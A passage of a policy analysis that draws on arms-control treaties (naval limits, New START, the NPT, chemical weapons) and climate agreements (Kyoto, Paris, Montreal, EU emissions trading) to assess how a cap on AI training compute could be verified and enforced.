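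Japan accepted three-fifths of the American total in return for concessions. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

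The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it could do without them because capital ships were enormous, shipyards built them in the open, and each took years to finish, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The British Admiralty knew espionage would miss a small excess in tonnage but was confident that a large one would be discovered.

Some navies built ships slightly over the limit. A ship's official displacement was its weight when ready for sea but without fuel, which observers could not work out by looking at the hull. Italy's Zara-class cruisers, officially within a 10,000-ton limit, came to more than 11,000. Germany accepted a 35,000-ton limit for battleships in an agreement with Britain and then built the *Bismarck* at about 41,000, roughly 17% over. Cheating on that scale allowed thicker armour or more speed, but a navy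 could not hide an extra battleship this way.

The powers did more to get around the treaty by legal means. Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. The dispute grew so heated that the negotiators dropped any limit on the number or total tonnage of smaller warships, according to the naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2018). They limited only the individual ships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies then built cruisers right up to those limits, which became the standard design. Britain, the United States and Japan did not cap their cruiser totals until 1930, in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which also suspended the building of replacement capital ships until the end of 1936. Limiting the size of each AI training run but not the number of runs would invite the same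 response from developers.

Any of the five parties to the Washington Naval Treaty could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Japan had come to want naval equality with the United States and Britain, and gave notice in December 1934. Its designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. Japan laid down the ship in 1937 and commissioned it in December 1941, seven years after giving notice, so its rivals had time to prepare. A developer that left a compute cap could start using chips it already owned in ways the cap had prohibited on the same day.

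### Warheads and launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on long-range missiles in 1972, limiting weapons that satellites could see. The agreements relied on satellites and other national intelligence because the Soviets rejected inspections as a cover for espionage (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed 15 years later, introduced inspectors and banned a whole class of land-based missiles. Each side posted 30 monitors outside a missile plant in the other's territory to measure anything leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a banned missile.

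New START, in force from February 2011, had the most refined system of counting. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 launchers (missiles and heavy bombers) and own up to 800 launchers in total, including those not ready for use. The 800-launcher limit was meant to slow a breakout from the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, but by convention each bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

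Each country declared where all its launchers were, updated the figures regularly and admitted up to 18 inspections a year. Because the declarations gave locations, inspectors could disprove one by finding a single extra missile at one base. With only a national total, they would have had to search the whole country. When inspectors came to count the warheads on a missile, the hosts opened its front end but put a soft cover over the contents, so that the warheads could be counted without revealing how they worked. The treaty also banned jamming the other side's satellites and hiding mobile missiles under nets.

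The treaties prescribed no penalty for a breach. The injured party could complain, respond in kind or leave. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and it withdrew from the treaty five years later. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is generally reluctant to act on violations and keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The five-year delay supports that criticism, and a similar delay would seriously undermine a compute cap.

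Russia suspended its participation in New START in early 2023 over American support for Ukraine. It stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then did the same. On-site inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Yet the US State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. In its 2024 report, it judged without the help of inspections that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Both countries had planned their forces around the limits and had little reason to quickly exceed them.

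New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me", but the United States gave no formal answer before the deadline. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, and Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries had no dialogue under way. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented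 summit*).

China is now the main obstacle to a new limit. The Trump administration wants China included, and a senior US official called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. China replies that its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China could use the same argument against a compute cap, since the US has about seven times its AI computing power. A common limit set well above China's level would leave it room to grow, but might not slow American companies.

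The United States and Russia also still had many warheads in reserve when New START ended. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines, though this would take months or years. It could load its bombers, for which it has up to 800 weapons, in days or weeks. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. If a limit on AI research compute let companies own more chips for other purposes, they would have a similar reserve and could redeploy it faster.

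### Nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 sets unequal limits. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits every other member to having no nuclear weapons. The only countries outside the treaty with nuclear weapons are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea. Uranium and plutonium in a nuclear power programme can also be used in bombs, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep accounts of the material.

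The accounts rest on estimates of how little material makes a bomb and how fast a state could make one. The IAEA sets the amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It normally checks every month, every three months or every year, depending on how close the material is to weapon-usable form. It measures enough containers to have a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Inspectors have to return before a cheater can finish a bomb, which is a practical version of the detection deadline in a repeated game. Critics say that a bomb may need only half to an eighth as much material, and that modern enrichment plants have made the inspection intervals too long. An AI limit would have the same problem if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model.

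The accounting has worked at declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection agreement for NPT members. States that wanted bombs built secret facilities instead. Iraq came close to making a weapon, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting. Other countries learned the extent of the programme only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The original negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants, and many governments would not have accepted inspectors who were allowed to go anywhere.

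After Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that lets inspectors visit many more sites and take samples almost anywhere in a country. No state is known to have built a secret nuclear-fuel plant while under a protocol, though these agreements are newer and have been tested less. Inspectors also rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, and they can rarely reach certainty quickly. Of the 132 states with protocols in force in 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 had undeclared activity.

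Detecting a violation did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Soon after the country accepted safeguards, the IAEA found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. After years of diplomacy, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, using a clause that lets a party leave on three months' notice, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty specifies no penalties for breaking it or for leaving. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto a response. The Council did impose sanctions on North Korea, but the country kept its weapons.

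Iran, unlike North Korea, accepted numerical caps. In a 2015 deal with six powers, it agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and to enrich it to no more than 3.67%. The negotiators chose these limits so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Inspectors reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and eventually enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States then turned to force to stop the programme, bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) describes the United States and Iran as being in a frozen war of rival blockades by November 2026. Iran exceeded the limits only after the United States had withdrawn the sanctions relief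 that rewarded compliance.

Article VI of the NPT also obliges all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. The United States and Russia have cut their stockpiles far below their Cold War peaks, but they still have thousands of warheads and are not negotiating further cuts. In comments that Russia Matters collected when New START was ending, one expert predicted that many non-nuclear states would see its expiry as proof that the two countries had abandoned Article VI. A compute agreement could cause similar resentment if it let today's AI leaders keep their lead in return for a vague promise to share benefits later.

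### Chemical and biological weapons

Two other treaties banned whole classes of weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare their stocks and any factories, including private ones, that make certain chemicals, and the OPCW inspects them. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, though none has done so.

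The Soviet Union helped to launch the biological convention, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site. Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing in part that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

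The chemical convention worked better. By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes in all, but it could not guarantee that the declarations were complete. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet its forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017. Investigators established who was responsible, whereas in the Soviet case the world had lacked evidence of a breach for more than a decade. But Russia vetoed attempts to take action in the Security Council.

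Inspections may not fully explain why the chemical and biological weapons treaties have different records, because chemical weapons are also easier to check than biological ones. A chemical arsenal is measured in tonnes and takes years to destroy, whereas a laboratory can grow a deadly microbe from a tiny sample and easily get rid of the evidence. An AI cap would resemble the chemical case as long as the dangerous activity needed a large building full of chips, but would become more like the biological case if small clusters were enough.

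### Three inspections or seven

A treaty can also fail because one side asks for more certainty than the other will provide. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations.

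Suppose the instruments registered 100 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors picked sites at random. If one tremor were a secret test, three inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have a 7% chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 27% and 53%. In practice, inspectors would choose the most suspicious sites, so these chances would be higher. Seven inspections would have been clearly better than three, but neither could have ruled out a single hidden test. Either might have deterred a long series, because a cheater would have had to escape detection year after year.

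The two governments never agreed on the number of inspections, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The ban they signed later that year covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which outsiders could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, and the two countries went on to conduct more than a thousand of them. The American negotiators had compared three inspections with the number they wanted, but in hindsight it would have been better to compare a ban with three inspections to no limit on underground tests at all. Officials who negotiate a compute cap will face the same choice between an imperfectly verified limit and no limit if they can verify most, but not all, of a rival's large data centres.

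### Conditions that predict success

Coe and Vaynman explain the shortage of arms-control agreements by a trade-off between transparency and security. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to detect cheating, but the same access can reveal how to attack or undermine the rival. If there is no level of access that satisfies both sides, they cannot make a deal. Their model also gives the condition for a deal without inspectors. Leaving aside a discount on future payoffs, it is

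[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ (lambda) is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ (tau) is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the programme costs. S is what the cheater loses when the deal collapses, and G is what success would bring compared with being caught. The left-hand side is the expected punishment and the right-hand side is the expected gain. With λ = 0.1, S = 10 and k = 1, the chance of detection must be at least 22% if G is 40, and at least 67% if G is 80. If G exceeds 110, even certain detection cannot make the deal hold, because the programme might succeed before anyone can react.

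The model fits the naval treaty well. Battleships took years to build, so λ was low, and they were hard to hide, so τ was high. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies because they could convert civilian factories and mobilise conscripts too quickly. Iraq in the 1990s shows the other half of the trade-off. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared, with reason, that the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and some of the disputed sites were palaces where he lived. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

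*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines what makes the trade-off between close inspection and secrecy severe. It sorts 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Close inspection of a widely used technology exposes many other secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of check | Warships and aircraft: agreements based on spying or limited access |
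| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern space weapons: almost no agreements |

AI seems to belong in the bottom right-hand corner, where almost every attempt at arms control failed. The study excluded components and supporting technologies such as microprocessors and electricity. Vaynman and Volpe expected most of these to belong in the same corner and knew of no international agreement limiting any of them, but noted that states had seen little benefit in trying. A cap on total compute would also avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would only need to check whether the total was too high, not whether a chip was doing civilian or military work. But they would still be entering buildings that hold valuable secrets, and a cap on only the compute used for research would require them to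 know what the chips were doing.

Baker is more hopeful. He reviewed inspection systems for three kinds of nuclear treaty (bans on acquiring weapons, limits on arsenals and bans on testing) and found that the strongest system of each kind had no known major failure. Each had grown out of a weaker one. He concludes that limits on very large AI training runs could become no harder to verify than those nuclear treaties were, provided that engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets and governments set up a modest inspection system that they can strengthen later. He did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI.

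The nuclear record is only partly reassuring, because few parties seriously tested how well the limits could be enforced. The United States and Russia agreed to further cuts in 2002 in a treaty that had no inspections of its own, and American intelligence officials expected Russia to comply simply because it could not afford a larger arsenal. Daley adds that some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting that neither could win, while a country that expected a lasting monopoly from AI would have no such reason for restraint. Limits are easy to enforce when nobody badly wants to exceed them, so an AI cap that actually slowed the leading companies would be harder to enforce than New START was for most of its life.

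Arms-control agreements also depend on political timing. Vaynman argues in a later book that they become possible when changes at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, make a rival's intentions uncertain. In Baker's history, shocks also create openings. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 made leaders take nuclear limits seriously, and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme led them to strengthen inspections. If AI follows the same pattern, governments may accept strict checks only after a serious accident, and they will be able to act quickly only if someone has already worked out how to carry out those checks.

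### Warheads and chips

Long-range nuclear weapons and AI chips differ in ways that make some parts of a cap harder and others easier.

| | Long-range nuclear weapons | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Parties needed | Two, though Washington now wants China as a third | The United States and China, plus the Netherlands and Taiwan to control new supply |
| Number to count | 1,550 deployed warheads on each side | Tens of millions of H100-equivalents |
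| Civilian use | None | Most of their work |
| Owners | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Speed of change | A missile type may serve for decades | World computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year |

The number of parties is not a serious obstacle to agreeing on limits. Five countries agreed to limit their navies in 1922, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has far more members. However, the United States and China have never agreed with each other to limit any of their own major weapons.

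Inspectors can also handle large numbers of chips by sampling them. If one chip in a hundred has gone missing from a data centre, checking 300 serial numbers at random gives a 95% chance of noticing, whether the site holds 20,000 chips or two million. Sampling cannot find chips at undeclared sites, which was the IAEA's weakness in Iraq. Renshaw and Hunnicutt mention reports of Nvidia chips reaching China through Southeast Asia despite US export controls, so some are already hard to trace. Chips also don't give off radiation that could help inspectors find them, as plutonium does.

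*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements any trained expert can repeat, while there is no comparable way to show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. A cap on chips avoids this problem, but it restricts only a means of producing dangerous AI, whereas a cap on warheads restricts the dangerous weapons themselves.

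Unlike warheads, chips have civilian uses, so a country that gives them up may lose medical research, software and company profits. A chip cap would therefore face much more opposition than a warhead cap, including from most of the companies whose cooperation inspectors would need.

The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention already require governments to make private firms keep records and admit inspectors. Firms worried that inspections would put them at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-weapon states volunteered to open their own commercial plants to the IAEA. By Baker's account, this was critical in winning over the other states. The cost of inspection should not be prohibitive. The IAEA spent about $150 million on nuclear verification in 2022, less than Anthropic spent on compute every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

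The hardest difference to overcome is how fast AI computing capacity grows. New START gave the United States and Russia seven years to come within its limits, and those limits still made sense until the treaty expired. If AI computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate for seven years, it would multiply more than 4,000-fold. Growth almost certainly cannot continue at that rate for so long, but even two years of it would mean an elevenfold increase. If negotiators took as long over a compute cap as they usually take over a weapons treaty, the cap they first proposed could end up restricting no one, or requiring companies to switch off most of their chips.

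## How climate and ozone agreements dealt with free-riders

Arms-control treaties mostly bound a few rivals that watched one another closely. Environmental agreements need far more parties, and most countries pollute too little to be worth punishing. Governments have tried binding national caps, self-chosen pledges, phase-outs backed by trade bans, and permits that companies must buy. The economist William Nordhaus has modelled a club of countries that imposes a tariff on non-members.

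### Kyoto's national caps

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, capped the greenhouse gas emissions of 38 developed countries from 2008 to 2012 at an average of about 5% below their 1990 level. The European Union had to cut its emissions by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no caps. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and could best afford to fix it.

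In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also binding developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the Protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The senators were right that emissions would grow in developing countries. China's carbon dioxide emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012.

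The American refusal also gave Russia unexpected bargaining power. The Protocol could take effect only when countries with 55% of the developed world's 1990 emissions ratified it, so without the United States it needed Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, months after the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. A compute agreement that took effect only once every leading developer had signed would give the last one to sign the same power.

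Under rules published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, a country that exceeded its Kyoto Protocol cap lost 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for every tonne of excess. It also had to submit a plan for getting back within its limit, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. The head of the UN Environment Programme said the new compliance system gave the Protocol "teeth", according to IEMA's *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases* (2006).

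The penalty worked like a loan. A country could emit an extra tonne now and give up 1.3 tonnes five years later, which is an interest rate of about 5.4% a year. Each country also negotiated its own next allowance, so it could ask for a bigger one to cover the deduction. The procedure was also slow. The committee could not begin until it had the countries' final emissions reports, and it could then take up to about seven months to reach a final finding, even without a hearing or an appeal. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* lists the lack of any real enforcement among Kyoto's failures.

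Canada escaped the penalty. Its emissions cap was 2,815 million tonnes over the five years, or 563 million a year, according to Environment Canada's *A Climate Change Plan for the Purposes of the Kyoto Protocol* (2007). It was emitting about 700 million a year. At that rate, it would have exceeded its cap by nearly 700 million tonnes and lost about 900 million tonnes from its next allowance. It could have avoided this by buying other countries' spare allowances, which its government said would cost about C$14 billion.

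Canada instead gave notice in December 2011 that it was leaving. The withdrawal took effect a year later, only two weeks before the five-year period ended (Fjellvang, 2015, *Why did Canada withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol?*), so there was no next allowance to deduct the penalty from. The UNFCCC secretariat could not say for certain whether Canada still owed full reports on its years as a member (*Canada’s withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol*, 2014). The UN's Law of the Sea convention avoids this problem by requiring countries that leave to meet the financial obligations they built up as parties. A compute agreement could include a similar clause, but someone would still have to collect what was owed.

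The countries that stayed complied. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that only nine of the 36 remaining countries emitted more than their caps, and all nine made up the difference by buying allowances or credits. As a group, the 36 beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But 2.2 billion of that was "hot air", spare allowances that mostly belonged to former communist countries whose industries had collapsed after 1990. Russia alone held a surplus of 5.8 billion tonnes over the whole period, according to Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the group's margin would have been a billion tonnes a year smaller. With both countries included and the hot air removed, the group would have exceeded its limit, though Shishlov and colleagues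 stress that neither change alone would have been enough.

### Paris's pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave up binding caps. Each country chooses its own target, reports on its progress and is supposed to make a stronger pledge every five years. A committee can advise a country that falls behind but cannot punish it.

These easy terms attracted almost every country, including China and India, but the pledges add up to much less than the agreement's goals require. The table gives the latest UNEP figures, from the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

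| Cut in global emissions from the 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries carry out their new pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to keep peak warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot | 18% | 45% |

Only about two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges. Even if all countries kept their latest pledges, the world would warm by about 2.6°C this century, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported.

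A country that sets its own target can also pick one it would have met anyway. In a thread summarising the UNEP report's findings, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj noted that the countries on track for their pledges had typically chosen targets that allowed much higher emissions than they were already heading for (Rogelj 2026). Meeting a pledge is therefore weak evidence that a country has held back its emissions. An AI company that promised to stay under a compute limit of its own choosing could likewise keep its word without changing its plans.

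The Paris Agreement may still have helped slow emissions growth. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Some of the slowdown came from solar and wind power, which became cheap faster than almost anyone had forecast. Nobody can say exactly how much of the slowdown the agreement caused. Cheap clean power makes climate pledges less expensive to keep, but AI developers have no comparable substitute for compute.

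The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. The agreement still has 194 parties, and no other country has left, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. The United States is also due to leave the parent climate convention in February 2027, under a formal notice in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that the American exit from Paris would cancel about 0.1°C of progress. Despite that loss, the other members can carry on without the United States, which would hardly be possible in a compute agreement.

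Near-universal membership makes it hard to strengthen the rules. The climate talks work by consensus, and in November 2026 they ended without the overall pact that the Turkish and Australian hosts had proposed. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They also report that countries failed to agree on guidance about what a pledge should contain, although the Paris Agreement, now eleven years old, relies on pledges.

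### Montreal's trade bans and payments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is among the most successful environmental treaties. It mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Countries first agreed to cut production in stages and later agreed to end it. Every UN member state has joined the treaty, and they have phased out nearly 99% of the substances it controls.

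The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading the controlled gases with countries outside the treaty. Members also agreed to stop importing products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. An outsider could still make CFCs, but it could not sell them to member countries or buy them there. The treaty took effect only when its members accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, so outsiders were shut out of a large market, and each new member made staying outside more expensive.

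The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Since 1991, a fund paid for by richer countries has also covered their additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India refused to sign in 1987 and joined only after the richer countries agreed to the fund. The fund has cost around $5 billion in more than thirty years.

Members rarely had to use the trade bans, so it is hard to tell how much the bans mattered. Other conditions were unusually favourable. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they developed substitutes quickly. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that Americans would gain many times more from fewer skin cancers than they would pay for the phase-out, even if no other country took part. The United States was therefore never in a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs. It mainly had to stop its factories from losing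 business to competitors in countries that stayed out, and the trade bans were well suited to that.

### The CFC-11 case

The Montreal Protocol required every country to stop making CFCs by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling more slowly since about 2012. Factories had used the gas to make insulating foam, which leaks it for decades, so some emissions were legal. But leaks from an ageing stock of foam should not rise sharply, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

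Monitoring stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan helped to find the source. Both recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind brought air from nearby industrial regions, and the spikes grew after 2013. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how researchers then used weather data and computer models to work out where the plumes had come from. Most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them.

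*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) found that emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, probably because of new production, according to a summary from Nature Asia. The rise accounted for at least 40–60% of the worldwide increase. The measurements could not identify the factories. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions that journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and that the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants.

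Emissions from eastern China then fell quickly. In 2019 they were about 5,000 tonnes, compared with an average of about 7,200 tonnes in 2008–2012.

The case is encouraging because outsiders discovered the breach without visiting China or relying on its reports. But about five years passed between the start of the increase and the first public evidence of it, and researchers needed another year to find the region. They could not trace the whole global rise because many parts of the world had no station close enough to detect local emissions, so The Conversation (2019) called for a larger network. China's government also had little reason to protect a few foam makers that were embarrassing it, and could close them with its own police. A government running a secret AI project would not send its police to close the project if it were exposed. Calculations also don't drift across borders as emissions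 do, so inspectors would need another way to find them.

### Europe's cap on companies

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, is the closest climate precedent for a legal cap on AI companies' computing power or energy. It limits the combined emissions of about 10,000 power stations and factories, along with some airlines and ships, and covers roughly 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. Each allowance permits one tonne of carbon dioxide. Authorities auction some allowances and give others away, and the total number falls each year.

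Companies can trade allowances. Suppose one factory can cut a tonne of emissions for €30 and another for €90. If an allowance costs €60, the first factory gains €30 by cutting an extra tonne and selling its allowance, and the second saves €30 by buying it. Total emissions stay the same, and the cuts happen where they cost least.

Each company measures its emissions under a plan approved by a regulator, mostly by recording how much fuel it burns. An accredited outside firm checks the annual report, and the company then hands over one allowance for each tonne emitted. If it is short, the authorities publish its name and fine it €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and it still owes the missing allowances. When an allowance costs €70, falling short therefore costs at least €170 per tonne. Companies responsible for nearly all the emissions comply. A power station cannot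 escape its debt by giving notice of withdrawal, as Canada did under the Kyoto Protocol.

Power stations and factories in the EU's trading system emitted about half as much in 2024 as in 2005. Recessions, renewable energy subsidies and cheaper gas contributed to the fall. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the trading system itself had prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the total. The effect was modest, partly because the authorities had issued too many allowances. Their price fell almost to zero in 2007 and stayed low for years after the 2008 financial crisis. The system became much stricter only after the EU began withdrawing surplus allowances from the market in 2019.

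Companies warned from the start about leakage, the risk that factories would move to countries with no carbon price. Studies of the early years found little sign of it, but this is weak reassurance because allowances were cheap and the industries most exposed to foreign competition received many of theirs free. The EU is now replacing the free allowances for some of these industries with a border levy. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser have owed a charge on the emissions from producing them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. Foreign producers that sell to Europe therefore face carbon costs similar to those of European producers. Many developing countries object to the levy as a trade barrier imposed by rich countries, and Chatterjee and Kung list it among the developing countries' grievances at the November talks.

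### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty. Members of his club would each adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution was caused by making them. He thought a tariff based only on the carbon in each product would be complicated to calculate and too weak to persuade countries to join, because most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border.

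He tested the idea in an economic model with 15 regions, carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne, and tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, the only stable clubs did almost nothing. At the two lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% or more. At $100, many regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, because joining cost them more than the tariff did.

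The six-developer example from Barrett's stability model also shows why the number of founding members matters. In that example, an outsider lost 1.5 by joining, so the agreement stopped growing at three members. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.4 on every outsider without losing anything itself. Three members then impose a total of 1.2, which is less than the 1.5 a fourth would lose by joining. Four members impose 1.6, so the fifth joins, and then the sixth. If each member's penalty rises to 0.6, three members are enough to bring in everyone. A club therefore needs either a harsh penalty or a large founding group, and the Montreal Protocol benefited from starting with two-thirds of the market.

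Nordhaus's tariff also addresses Barrett's worry that punishment hurts those who impose it. A small tariff can leave a large importing country slightly better off, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. This makes the threat easier to believe. But the model leaves out retaliation, and countries that face a tariff usually respond with one of their own, which could make the club costly for its members.

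A uniform tariff on non-members would also probably violate World Trade Organization rules, and Nordhaus accepted that governments would have to change them. Poorer countries would have to choose between a carbon price designed by richer ones and a tariff on their exports. The regions in his model choose only once and simultaneously, whereas a real club would have to survive changes of government. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, founded a "Climate Club" in 2022 but left out the tariff.

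### Tradable compute allowances

A government could copy the EU system by issuing allowances for AI research compute and letting developers trade them. It would control total research compute however many developers there were, and the market price would show how much an extra unit was worth to them. It could also require data-centre operators to report compute use, as power stations report fuel use.

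Trading works for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, but with compute, it matters who holds it. If five developers each receive 20 units and one buys 15 from each of the others, the total is still 100, but that company now has 80 and can attempt a training run four times as large as anyone could before. Trading could therefore defeat a limit meant to keep the most capable model below some level, so the government would need a ceiling for each company as well as a total. A rich developer might also buy allowances only to keep them from its competitors.

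The choice of baseline would also cause problems. Kyoto gave some countries surplus allowances, known as "hot air", by basing their allocations on a past year when they had polluted more. If a government based compute allowances on the number of chips each company owned at the end of next year, companies would rush to buy chips before then. An auction would avoid this but favour the companies with the most money.

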